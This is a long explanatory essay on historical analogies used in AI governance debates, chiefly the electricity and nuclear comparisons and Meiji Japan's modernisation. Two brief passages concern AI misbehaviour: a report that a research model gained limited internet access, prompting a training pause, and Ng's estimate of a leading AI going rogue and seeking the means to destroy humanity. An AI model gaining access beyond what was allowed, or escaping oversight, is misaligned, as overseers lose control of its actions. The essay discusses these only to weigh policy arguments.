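# Historical analogies for governing advanced AI: lessons and limits of past technological modernisation and resistance

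## What makes a past episode an argument about AI?

A historical analogy is an argument that what held in a past episode will hold in a present one because the two are alike in relevant ways. Such arguments are common in the debate over advanced AI, which here means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, and those now approaching that level. Writers cite Meiji Japan, which industrialised rapidly after 1868; the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in the 1810s; and the attempts to control nuclear weapons after 1945. They use these episodes to argue about how fast AI should advance and who should decide.

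As of December 2026, the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had found with its model Claude. Anthropic's rival OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November that would slow some steps in AI development. Axios reported that David Sacks, an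 adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

Both supporters and opponents of tighter controls on AI use historical analogies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was a precedent for regulating technology, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented important data while governments were making policy, and uses this history to argue for transparency. It adds that AI companies do not necessarily share those companies' motives. Opponents of broad controls tend to prefer electricity as the precedent.

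### The parts of the argument

Every historical analogy uses a past episode, the source case, to address a present situation, the target case, which here is advanced AI. The argument starts from a result in the source case, where a policy worked or failed, or a group won or lost. It then names features that the two cases share and claims that those features explain the result. It must also show that no difference between the cases breaks the link between those features and the result. If all this holds, a similar result is likely in the target case.

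People often dispute an analogy by counting similarities and differences, which settles little because the differences between two historical situations "almost always outnumber the similarities", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* (2016). A difference matters when it bears on the link the analogy relies on. The same essay gives a second reason for caution: historians seldom agree on what lessons to draw from the source case. American hawks and doves both cite Vietnam, for example. Doves cite it as proof of the limits of American power, while hawks cite the atrocities that followed in Laos and Cambodia as a reason to use that power more assertively.

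### A worked example: AI as electricity

One popular argument holds that AI is like electricity, so governments should regulate its uses and not the technology itself. The computer scientist Andrew Ng gives a full version in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

1. Result: governments regulated particular uses of electricity, such as appliances and house wiring, and electricity brought enormous gains in wellbeing.
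2. Shared feature: AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, with too many uses for anyone to list.
3. Link: regulating uses worked because the danger of a general-purpose technology lies in what people do with it.
4. Differences: AI differs from electricity in many ways, but none of them puts danger in the technology itself.
5. Conclusion: governments should regulate the uses of AI and not AI as such.

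Ng illustrates this with the electric motor. A motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application, and a regulator can say what might go wrong only when the application is known. Ng applies this to rules that single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run a machine in a bioweapons laboratory, so Ng argues that it makes sense to regulate weapons and medical devices rather than horsepower. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) imagines a Department of Electricity, set up in 1900 to write one code for everything with a battery, a motor or a wire, and argues that it would have failed. It contrasts this with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which supervised all uses of atomic energy from 1946. Many energy analysts blame that centralised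 authority and its successor for the slow licensing of American reactors.

The history in the first step is roughly right but too simple, because public authorities regulated the supply of electricity as well as its uses. New York forced companies to bury their overhead wires around 1890, after a series of deaths. American engineers and insurers agreed a national wiring code in 1897, and Britain created a Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build a national grid. Someone who wanted controls on the large data centres that train AI could therefore cite the same source case.

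The conclusion depends mostly on the third and fourth steps, the claim that danger lies only in how a technology is used. Ng states this claim explicitly in a later piece, *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, which compares AI to a laptop that is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it. The conclusion follows from that claim with little help from the electricity analogy, and if the claim is false of AI, further similarities between AI and electricity can't make the argument work. The horsepower comparison also depends on this claim, because it works only if a larger model can't cause any kind of harm that a smaller one couldn't.

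Ng defends the claim with an estimate about AI that uses no historical evidence. For an AI system to wipe out humanity within a century, a leading system would have to go rogue (a chance below 1 in 1,000), other leading systems would have to fail to stop it (below 1 in 100), and it would have to gain the means (below 1 in 100). Multiplying these gives a chance below 1 in 10 million. Ng offers the figures as a hypothetical illustration of the method. The result is especially sensitive to the second figure, which has to be the chance that the other systems fail once one has already gone rogue. If the leading systems share training methods, whatever made one of them go wrong may well have affected the others too.

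Critics dispute the comparison of AI with instruments. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which describes an "analogy trap" in AI policy, argues that such comparisons fail because AI systems also behave as actors, with effects that nobody can fully predict or trace to one person. OpenAI's research model had no customers when it gained internet access, which complicates the view that a system in a company's data centre is, in Ng's words, "essentially a piece of math". The Spectator Australia's essay jokingly concedes that a war of the machines against humanity would prove it wrong.

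The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2021) accepts the comparison between AI and electricity but does not find it reassuring. Bryson points out that governments would still have to regulate nuclear weapons no matter how much clean power the world got from perfectly safe nuclear plants. Ng's distinction between a technology and its uses still holds, because a weapon is a use. But we can't infer from the benefits of a general-purpose technology how strict the rules on its worst uses should be.

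### How officials have used analogies, well and badly

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard political scientist Richard Neustadt and historian Ernest May, is the standard manual on checking such arguments. According to an outline of the method published by NASA's history office, an official facing a decision first separates what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. The official then writes down the similarities and differences between the present situation and each analogy that comes to mind. The official also asks "What is the story?" instead of "What is the problem?" to learn how the situation arose, and asks what new evidence would change each presumption.

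The method separates what is known, unclear and presumed in the electricity argument. It is known that AI has a great many uses, but unclear how far a model's dangers grow with its size. People who make the argument presume that all the danger lies in the uses. A model that caused serious trouble before anyone had built a product from it would be evidence against that presumption.

Neustadt and May describe a decision made without such evidence. In 1976 American health officials, with the pandemic of 1918 in mind, planned to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. An adviser named Alexander asked what information might make them change course and never got an answer. *Book Review of Thinking Time* (Garzon, 2023) summarises Neustadt and May's model of good practice, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers began with loose references to Pearl Harbor and the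 Suez crisis, then tested those analogies and dropped them. They also studied Soviet history. The Soviet military's habit of secrecy suggested that its ships would rather accept a blockade than let Americans board them.

The book aims only for marginal improvements. In an earlier review, Margaret Jane Wyszomirski complained that it never compares its cases systematically. A single well-handled crisis also cannot show that careful use of history produced the good outcome.

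Stronger evidence that analogies affect decisions comes from *Analogies at War*, by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992). Khong used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to test whether analogies shaped the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam or were only added afterwards to justify them. Three cases dominated: the Korean War; the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler; and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954. Khong argues that officials used these analogies to process information and judge their options, and that together the analogies can account for the choices made.

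Khong examined the February decision to bomb North Vietnam and the July decision to send ground troops. Officials relied most on the Korean analogy, according to a reader's review of his book, also titled *Analogies at War* (2021). The review also reports Khong's more troubling finding that leaders held on to their analogies as evidence mounted that they were on the wrong course. Record, in an essay for the US Air Force's Air University, likewise traces the intervention to the supposed lessons of Munich. This evidence covers one government and one war, so it cannot show how often analogies mislead, but it does suggest that the history cited in policy debates can influence decisions.

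Officials will keep using analogies, because under time pressure and uncertainty they have little else to go on. A Foreign Policy Research Institute essay therefore proposes treating an analogy as the start of an inquiry and comparing several episodes instead of one. Comparing several guards against a habit the essay documents, of using each crisis as the analogy for the next. Memories of the First World War influenced the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, the Balkan wars then shaped the response to Libya in 2011, and Libya shaped the response to Syria.

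### Two surveys of analogies for AI

People have compared AI to many things. *AI is Like…*, a review by the Institute for Law & AI, includes comparisons as different as a societal pollutant and a usurper of human decision-making authority. Two surveys examine the historical comparisons more closely.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024), of the American research organisation RAND, compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer asked, among other things, whether each technology posed security or safety risks, had both civilian and military uses, was expensive to develop, and involved physical things that a regulator could control. For nuclear technology, all four answers are yes. Encryption was risky and had both kinds of use, but it was cheap to develop and consisted mostly of knowledge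 and software, and American export controls failed to stop its spread. The internet posed no overt danger to human safety at its start. Genetic engineering was risky and involved controllable materials such as cell cultures, but the barriers to entry were low.

Vermeer finds no perfect match and gives conditional advice. International controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that could do broad harm, is expensive to build and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The internet's looser arrangements may suit AI with minimal risks. For AI that is both dangerous and widely accessible, Vermeer points to genetic engineering and warns against copying the controls on encryption. Choosing the right precedent therefore depends on facts about AI that history cannot supply. It also depends on which cases are considered. Vermeer picked these four mainly because influential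 people were already proposing them as models. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper from George Washington University, examines commercial flight alongside biotechnology and the internet.

The other survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), covers a single source case in depth. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, and kept 43. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful in three ways even without close similarity.

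A past episode can supply concepts for governing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side dared to strike first, into a proposal that rival states deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. A past episode can also serve as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it seemed to lock in American superiority. Finally, a precedent can make bolder options respectable. Serious people once proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, so a comparable proposal for AI is at least open to discussion.

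Hatz's reply works against anyone who demands overall resemblance, but not all three uses can do without a link. Borrowing a concept involves no prediction and can even help to show where two cases differ. A warning is a prediction, so anyone who infers from 1946 that rivals will reject an AI agreement favouring one country must believe that perceived unfairness made the earlier plan fail and that states would react the same way now. The bold precedent proves least, since nations discussed international control but never adopted it. Hatz's selection rules also favour the analogy. They exclude works that discuss it without engaging closely with a nuclear case, or that make no recommendations for AI, so scholars who thought the comparison a waste of time are unlikely to appear among the 43.

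Claims that AI differs from a past technology need the same checking as claims that it resembles one. A common objection to the nuclear comparison is that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. Röhrlich answers that states drew that line through long negotiation, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreement about where it lay.

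### The families of cases

Vermeer and Hatz compare AI with other technologies. Many other analogies compare today's societies with earlier ones that had to decide what to do about a new technology, and these need a few more terms. Modernisation is a deliberate effort by a state or society to adopt new technology together with the institutions needed to use it. In modernisation from above, rulers decide on the change and enforce it, and the people affected have little say. Most modernising states were engaged in catch-up, adopting technology that already worked elsewhere. AI laboratories, however, are developing technology that nobody has yet, which is one reason some writers think AI has no precedent.

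Restraint means deciding not to develop or use a technology, or to delay it, despite strong reasons to go ahead. Participation means that affected people have a say in decisions about a technology, through anything from consultation to a binding vote. It is easy to confuse with co-optation, in which a decision-making body brings in outside groups and wins their support without giving them control. In a planned, participatory transition, a public authority sets the pace and terms of a change of technology in advance, and affected people share in the decisions.

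People who dispute these cases often disagree about why societies adopt technologies. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops and changes society largely regardless of what people choose. Military-economic competition is a more specific explanation, in which a society is under pressure to adopt a technology because rivals that adopt it become stronger or richer. The difference matters for AI because an agreement among rivals could relieve competitive pressure but would change little if determinism were true. The lessons in the table are the ones people usually draw, and some of them rest on disputed history.

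| Family of cases | Example | Lesson usually drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Modernisation from above | Meiji Japan, from 1868 | A determined state can adopt new technology fast and keep its independence |
| Refusal | Tokugawa Japan and firearms, from the 1600s | A society can turn away from a technology, at least until a stronger rival arrives |
| Popular resistance | The Luddites in England, from 1811 | Fighting the machines fails, and later generations are better off for it |
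| Restraint | Biologists' pause on some genetic engineering experiments, 1974–75 | Experts who agree on a danger can stop work until safety rules exist |
| Planning with participation | The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public agency for dams and electric power, from 1933 | A public body can plan a technological change together with the people it affects |

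## How did Meiji Japan modernise, and who took part in the decisions?

*AI in Japan* (2025), OpenAI's economic plan for the country, invokes the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the change of government that began Japan's industrialisation. OpenAI writes that "few nations have reinvented themselves as dramatically as Japan" and presents AI as the next chance to do so. The plan relies on data centres and the energy to run them, education, and "an inclusive and participatory social infrastructure".

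Under the participatory heading, OpenAI recommends partnerships with companies, universities and research institutes, and flexible copyright rules that attract AI developers. It proposes no vote or consultation for people whose work AI will change. OpenAI mostly uses "participatory" to mean that everyone can use AI and benefit from it, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't give people a say in decisions.

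Japan's digital minister made a related argument in June 2026, warning that the country could become an "AI colony" unless it pressed ahead with development, according to AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026). The argument is based on military and economic competition, and Japan's leaders reasoned in much the same way in the 1860s. Their success makes Meiji Japan the favourite example of people who want a country to adopt a technology fast. How the reforms came about determines whether it is also an example of participation.

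### The reforms in order

Before 1868 the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, governed Japan through some 260 to 300 domains, each with its own lord and hereditary warriors, the samurai. American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, and Western powers then imposed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted their citizens from its courts. In January 1868 samurai from two large domains, Satsuma and Choshu, took power in the name of the fifteen-year-old emperor.

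In April the new government announced its aims in the five short articles of the Charter Oath. One article promised to set up deliberative assemblies and decide all matters by public discussion. Another promised to seek knowledge throughout the world to strengthen imperial rule. An early draft had specified a council of lords, but Kido Takayoshi, one of the new leaders, substituted wording that left open who would sit in the assemblies. Representatives of the domains met in 1869 and voted down a proposal to let samurai stop wearing swords. The government soon reduced their assembly to an advisory role and abolished it in 1873.

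The government did much more to keep the promise to seek knowledge, but it first needed control of the country. In 1869 the lords formally returned their land to the emperor and stayed on as governors. In August 1871, after bringing troops from friendly domains to Tokyo, the government abolished every domain, including Satsuma and Choshu, and put its own officials in charge of new prefectures. It ordered the lords to move to Tokyo, but took over their debts and let them keep a tenth of their domains' revenue.

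A few months later, many of the country's leaders left on a tour of the United States and Europe that lasted until 1873. Iwakura Tomomi, a court noble and senior minister, led the party of about a hundred officials and students. *Early Meiji Japan and Public History* (Austin and Best, 2022) describes how the Iwakura Mission hoped to revise the treaties but realised in Washington that Japan was in no position to do so. Its members instead recorded how Western governments, factories, farms and schools worked.

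The government also brought foreigners to Japan. A purchasing agent for the shogunate had advised buying "a live machine", meaning an instructor, along with "a dead machine". Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, count 2,400 foreigners on the government's payroll, who supplied 9,506 person-years of training. More than half of that time went to schools, colleges, and ministries building railways, telegraphs and other networks. According to Austin and Best, the salaries of 130 foreigners took three-fifths of the budget of the ministry responsible for mines in 1879. The government planned to replace the foreigners with Japanese trainees as soon as possible, so that the country would not come to depend on them.

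The government made schooling compulsory in 1872. Many parents needed their children's labour and resented the fees, and the education ministry admitted in an 1877 report that people did not yet see education as useful. Even so, between 1874 and 1879 attendance rose from 40 to 58 percent of boys and from 15 to 23 percent of girls. In January 1873 the government introduced conscription, drafting young men of every class for three years. This ended the samurai's monopoly on bearing arms, though families could buy a son out for 270 yen.

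The new land tax of 1873 paid for much of the programme. Farmers had previously handed over a share of their rice harvest. Now they owed 3 percent of their land's assessed value in cash each year, whatever the harvest. This gave the state a predictable income and moved the risk of a bad year onto the farmer. Juhász and colleagues estimate that by 1884 Japan collected eight times as much tax per person as China. Japan spent 11 percent of its budget on education in 1880.

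The government first hoped that private firms would build modern industry with cheap credit and subsidies. Many went bankrupt in the early 1870s for lack of skills and capital, so the state founded its own enterprises. The best known is the Tomioka silk mill of 1872, which had French machines and instructors. It trained young women who took its methods to other mills. Most state factories lost money, and in 1880 the government decided to sell them. Mitsubishi acquired the Nagasaki shipyard in the 1880s, and Mitsui bought Tomioka in 1893. Buyers with political connections often paid far less than the state had spent, so a few large companies later profited from enterprises whose early losses taxpayers had covered.

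### Technical knowledge in Japanese

Most of these reforms were in place by 1875, but industry responded slowly. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports from 1868 to 1883, with no upward trend. Their share then rose steeply until 1896 and settled at around 60 percent. Juhász and colleagues argue that the main change between the reforms and this rise was in the supply of technical books that Japanese people could read.

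In 1870, they find, 84 percent of technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Translation into Japanese was especially hard because the language had no words for most of the new machines. Translators had to agree on new words, and a publisher who paid for a translation couldn't stop a rival from paraphrasing it. Private firms therefore had little reason to do the work, although the whole country would gain from it.

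The state solved this problem, starting before the Restoration. The shogunate's Institute of Barbarian Books issued an English–Japanese pocket dictionary in 1862, and a much larger dictionary followed in 1871. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines the characters for "electric" and "message". Juhász and colleagues found that 74 percent of the people they could identify who translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. The number of technical books in the national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

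The founding of Japan's first cotton mill shows how much difference a dictionary could make. The lord of Satsuma had an English book on spinning that his adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, couldn't read. Someone in Nagasaki spent a year translating it into Dutch, which Ishikawa knew. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after Ishikawa entered the lord's service.

To test whether the books caused the growth, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had most to gain from them. They compared 460 English-language manuals, covering trades from yarn to charcoal, with summaries of British patents issued between 1780 and 1852. For each industry *i* they calculated

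relevance of *i* = (P · Mᵢ) / (‖P‖ ‖Mᵢ‖)

Here P is a list of how often each word appears in the patents, and Mᵢ is the same list for the industry's manuals. Both lists give extra weight to distinctive words. The score is 1 if the two texts use words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Textile yarn scored highest, at about 0.15, while lead scored below 0.01. The measure uses no information about what the Japanese chose to translate, which matters because officials may have translated most for the industries they already expected to succeed.

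Between the early 1880s and about 1910, Japanese exports grew faster in industries with higher scores. When one industry scored one standard deviation higher than another, its exports grew 12 percentage points faster per year and its productivity 1.2 points faster. Countries that spoke one of the four well-supplied European languages show a similar but weaker pattern, while the rest of the world does not. From 1875 to 1880, Japanese industries with high scores grew more slowly than others, as they did elsewhere in Asia. The relationship became clearly positive only when the period studied extended to 1895 or later, after the books had appeared.

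This is good evidence that usable knowledge mattered, and the result holds when the economists leave out textiles or sales to Asia. It is weaker evidence that books were the main cause, because the scores account for only about 11 percent of the differences in export growth among Japanese industries. In the 1880s the government also ended a bout of inflation and began selling its factories, and the first large private spinning mill opened in Osaka in 1883. Comparing industries rules out causes that affected all of them equally, but not causes that favoured mechanised production. Juhász and colleagues call technical knowledge necessary but not sufficient, since Communist China also published technical books on a huge scale and grew little until after 1976.

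Knowledge also did little to modernise a country whose government did not want it. In *Ideology and Economic Change*, Ma and Rubin (2024) argue that Japan turned to the West decades before China did in large part because their political structures differed. Tokugawa Japan was feudal and decentralised, while China had a centralised bureaucracy whose official ideology changed only after Japan defeated China in 1895. Chinese reformers then borrowed from the Meiji reforms.

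The history supports OpenAI's proposals on education better than its use of the word "participatory". But Meiji leaders spent heavily to avoid lasting dependence on foreign experts, whereas OpenAI is a foreign supplier proposing partnerships. The digital minister's fear of becoming a colony is closer to the Meiji leaders' thinking. Translation was also especially suited to catching up, because manuals contain only what somebody already knows.

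### How the samurai lost their income

Reformers who take away privileges risk a counter-attack from those who held them. Samurai families made up about 5 percent of the population, and their hereditary stipends took up about 30 percent of the national budget, according to *Meiji Revolution* (Kitaoka, 2019), a lecture by the historian who then headed Japan's aid agency, JICA. Samurai Archives, a history wiki, puts the stipends at up to half of state revenue in the early 1870s. In 1876 the government forced all recipients to exchange their stipends for bonds.

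The bonds were worth between five and fourteen times a family's yearly stipend and paid 5 to 7 percent interest, with the best terms for the smallest stipends. A bond worth fourteen years' stipend at 7 percent paid 98 percent of the old income each year, while one worth five years' stipend at 5 percent paid only 25 percent. The wealthiest samurai therefore lost up to three-quarters of their income. The poorest kept most of theirs, but it was often too small to live on, and inflation soon reduced its value further.

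In *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, Yamada (2022) explains why this did not bring down the government. Authoritarian reformers can remove bad institutions by force, but the elites who lose out may be strong enough to destabilise the country, so many regimes co-opt them. In Yamada's account, Meiji Japan instead redeployed its displaced elites. Samurai lost their hereditary stipends but became officials, teachers, police officers and army officers, jobs that suited their education.

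Career data fit this account. Matsumoto and Okazaki (2017), in *Mobility and Continuity of Political Elites over Phases of Regime Change*, collected records of 2,980 members of the government elite after 1868. *Change in Membership and Ranking of the Elites*, Stanford FSI's summary of Okazaki's findings, reports that once the reformers held power, people from outside the old elite continued to find it easier to enter the new one. Former elites also returned, and the ranking within the elite again came to resemble the old social order. Directories from 1903 to 1939 show that people of samurai descent still held 12 to 32 percent of places in various elite occupations.

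Some samurai were dissatisfied with redeployment and revolted in several regions. In 1877 Saigo Takamori, a hero of the Restoration who had left the government four years earlier, led the largest revolt, the Satsuma Rebellion. The new conscript army defeated it within months. The reforms had harmed these rebels, but most of them wanted their old status back rather than a wider share in government.

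*Reverse Modernization Analysis* (Yamada, 2023) compares how Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy deprived vested interests of political power before their economies modernised. Yamada concludes from the Japanese case that institutions favourable to growth developed there despite the absence of political participation. The term "vested interest" needs care when applied to AI. Like samurai living on stipends, translators whose trade is disappearing can try to block a change, but taxpayers don't support them.

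### Who had a say

A small circle of former samurai and court nobles made nearly all the decisions described so far. They chose the route of the first railway in December 1869 at a secret meeting in a senior minister's house. They invited Harry Parkes, the British minister to Japan, who therefore had more influence over the line from Tokyo to Yokohama than the people who lived along it. The leaders also argued among themselves. *The Flexible Structure of Politics in Meiji Japan* (Banno and Ohno, 2010) describes factions that had different goals, such as industry, military strength and a parliament, and kept forming new coalitions.

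Most other people could influence the reforms only by resisting them. The government's notice on conscription had called military service a "blood tax", and some villagers believed that officials would take their blood. Riots broke out across western Japan in 1873. Crowds attacked schools and officials' houses, and in one region they murdered members of outcaste communities, who had been granted legal equality by the government two years before. The army put down the riots and conscription continued.

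Farmers had more success against the land tax. After large revolts in Ibaraki and Mie in late 1876, the government cut the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent in January 1877. Ministers feared that the farmers would join forces with rebellious samurai. A popular verse credited the cut to the farmers' bamboo spears. The protesters changed a central part of the programme, but the authorities punished tens of thousands of people in Mie for the revolt.

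A peaceful campaign for an elected assembly began in 1874 with a petition from several former ministers. The campaign, known as the Freedom and People's Rights Movement, started among samurai and spread to landowners and ordinary villagers. Petitions in 1880 gathered more than 200,000 signatures. Local study groups drafted their own constitutions, including one of 204 articles that a teacher and his neighbours wrote in Itsukaichi, a small town west of Tokyo. The government responded with a law that required police permission for political meetings.

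In 1881 newspapers revealed that officials planned to sell state assets in Hokkaido to well-connected businessmen for less than 400,000 yen, though the assets had cost about 14 million. During the outcry Okuma Shigenobu, a leading minister, was pressing for a parliament within two years. His colleagues expelled him from the government, but they cancelled the sale and promised a parliament by 1890. Public pressure helped to win a parliament, but the public had no part in designing it. Ito Hirobumi, who was born into a very low-ranking samurai family and became the first prime minister, studied constitutions in Europe and wrote Japan's constitution in secret with a few assistants. The emperor presented it as a gift to the nation in February 1889.

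Only men aged 25 or over who paid at least 15 yen a year in direct national taxes could vote in the first election, in July 1890. They numbered about 450,000, or just over 1 percent of the population, and most were landowners. The law also barred women from attending political meetings. Hokkaido and Okinawa elected no representatives.

Kitaoka nevertheless calls the Meiji period a democratic revolution, with some justification. The lower house could refuse to increase the budget, and opposition parties held a majority from the start. Okuma returned in 1898 to lead a party cabinet, which Prussia never had, although its constitution had served as a model. Ministers had also considered popular participation early. In 1873 Okubo Toshimichi, whom critics called a dictator, argued that a government without it would be weak.

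The order of events largely reconciles Kitaoka's account with Yamada's. Ministers abolished the domains, founded the schools and imposed the land tax before the first national election, and manufactured exports began to surge seven years before it. Participation came later and was partly a reaction to those reforms. Meiji Japan is therefore a poor precedent for a participatory transition. It shows that a state can industrialise quickly while excluding most people from decisions. It can't show that the exclusion was necessary, and the reforms survived the one major concession the government made to angry farmers.

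### The costs

Kitaoka stresses that few people died, about 35,000 including those killed in the Satsuma Rebellion. He calls this 1 percent of the French Revolution's toll and 0.1 percent of the Russian Revolution's. The comparison is uneven, because the French figure includes the Napoleonic wars and the Russian figure includes Stalin's victims, while the Japanese count stops in 1877. It therefore leaves out the roughly 80,000 Japanese soldiers who died in the 1904–05 war with Russia, fought by the army that the reforms created. Still, 35,000 is a low number for a change of regime, and Kitaoka plausibly argues that leaving a place for the defeated helped to keep it low.

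Deaths in battle were also only part of the harm. The policies that ended inflation after 1881 drove down the price of rice while the land tax stayed fixed in cash, and many indebted farmers lost their land. Thousands of them rebelled in Chichibu, north-west of Tokyo, in 1884, and the government sent in troops.

Women and girls from farming families did most of the work in the textile mills that earned much of Japan's export income. Recruiters often paid an advance to the father, which the daughter had to work off. Shifts of twelve hours or more were common, cotton mills ran through the night, and tuberculosis spread in the crowded dormitories. In 1886, more than a hundred women at a silk mill in Kofu walked out and won some concessions. Many historians count this as Japan's first factory strike. Parliament did not pass a law limiting the working hours of women and children until 1911. The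 law took effect in 1916, and women worked night shifts in the mills until 1929.

The Ainu, the indigenous people of the northern island the government renamed Hokkaido in 1869, lost most of their land to settlers. Officials treated Ainu hunting grounds as state property, restricted salmon fishing and banned customs such as tattooing. An 1899 law offered Ainu families small plots on condition that they farmed them.

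In the south, the Ryukyu Kingdom had paid tribute to China and was also subject to Satsuma. The Japanese government sent troops and police in 1879, removed the king and made the islands Okinawa Prefecture. Kitaoka mentions the kingdom mainly when discussing the military expedition Japan sent to Taiwan in 1874 to support its claim to the Ryukyus. Okinawans first voted in a national election in 1912.

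Japan forced a treaty on Korea in 1876, much as the Americans had forced one on Japan, then took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. Austin and Best observe that the museums and monuments in Japan's old ports celebrate how Japan recovered its sovereignty but leave out that it took sovereignty from others. They also argue that Japan's success disproved European theories of racial hierarchy but let its leaders claim superiority over the rest of Asia. The digital minister's warning about colonies omits that Japan, having escaped colonisation, colonised its neighbours.

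Historians disagree about how much of this to attribute to the Meiji reforms. Kitaoka admits that the constitution had a serious weakness, because only a group of ageing founders could settle disputes between the cabinet, parliament and the military. The army escaped control after they died. But he argues that each generation is responsible for repairing the institutions it inherits, so the leaders of 1868 are not to blame for the wars of the 1930s. This is a fair defence as far as those wars are concerned, but it does not cover Okinawa, Taiwan or Korea, where the founders of the Meiji state made the decisions themselves.

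### Japan as a model for other countries

American officials and scholars recommended the Meiji example to poor countries long before OpenAI cited it. According to modernisation theory, which was influential in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, all societies pass through similar stages on the way from tradition to industry. The economist Walt Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, dated Japan's industrial "take-off" to between 1878 and 1900. Edwin Reischauer, a Harvard historian who was the American ambassador in Tokyo from 1961 to 1966, presented Japan as proof that an Asian country could modernise without a communist revolution.

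Some objections to modernisation theory date from its beginnings. When American and Japanese scholars met at Hakone in 1960 to define modernisation, the Americans proposed measurable criteria, such as literacy, urbanisation and the use of machine power. Several Japanese participants, who had lived through the war, asked why democracy was missing from the list. The Canadian historian E. H. Norman had already argued in 1940 that a revolution controlled from above had left Japan with a poor peasantry and an authoritarian state. The American historian John Dower revived Norman's work in 1975 and accused the modernisation scholars of shaping their accounts of Japan's past to suit American Cold War policy.

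Defenders answered that explaining how Japan grew did not mean praising everything its rulers did. They also pointed out that Norman wrote when militarism seemed the natural result of Japan's modernisation, whereas by the 1960s Japan was a prosperous democracy with a parliament that dated from 1890. Aid agencies and development researchers still make a version of this argument. Kitaoka gave his lecture partly because he believes developing countries can use Japan's experience, and Banno and Ohno wrote for a research programme on leadership in such countries.

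South Korea adopted the model most deliberately. Park Chung Hee, who ruled from 1961 to 1979, had trained at Japan's Imperial Army Academy and admired the Meiji reformers. According to Juhász and colleagues, he founded an institute to select foreign technologies and adapt them for Korean firms. The number of researchers in government institutes rose from 2,135 in 1965 to 5,628 in 1970. Park also borrowed from Meiji politics in 1972, when he imposed a constitution that ended direct presidential elections and named it *Yushin*, the Korean reading of the characters for "restoration" in Meiji Restoration.

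Anyone who recommends the Meiji model today has to say whether its technical policies can be separated from its political ones. Much of the translation and schooling probably can be, since neither depends on censorship or colonies. The funding is harder to separate. Once Japanese landowners had a parliament, their representatives cut the government's budget in the first session and later campaigned for a lower land tax. Had they held that power in 1873, the government might have had much less money for schools, railways and foreign teachers.

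## Did Tokugawa Japan show that a society can refuse a technology?

The Meiji leaders modernised because they feared the Western powers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had ruled since 1603, faced no comparable threat for most of their time in power, and a popular story holds that this freedom allowed them to abandon firearms. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made the story the main example in a theory of how far people control technology. Dafoe developed the theory as an academic, published a paper on it in 2015, and explained it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit.

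In Dafoe's account, Japan had guns and cannon when the Tokugawa took power. The shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. Japan lived this way for about 200 years. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open to trade. Dafoe argues that the Japanese had made a real choice, but that it was "time limited" because it lasted only as long as the West left them alone. By the same reasoning, a country that declines to build advanced AI could hold out only until a rival with advanced AI put pressure on it.

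### Who controls technological change?

Dafoe was responding to a long-running academic dispute. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as a force with its own direction, which people mostly serve. A later generation, the social constructivists, replied that close study of an invention never reveals such a force, only people with competing ideas and interests, and several designs that might have won. They also objected on political grounds. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars in the field widely see such determinism as antidemocratic, because people who think a technology is unavoidable are unlikely to demand a say in it.

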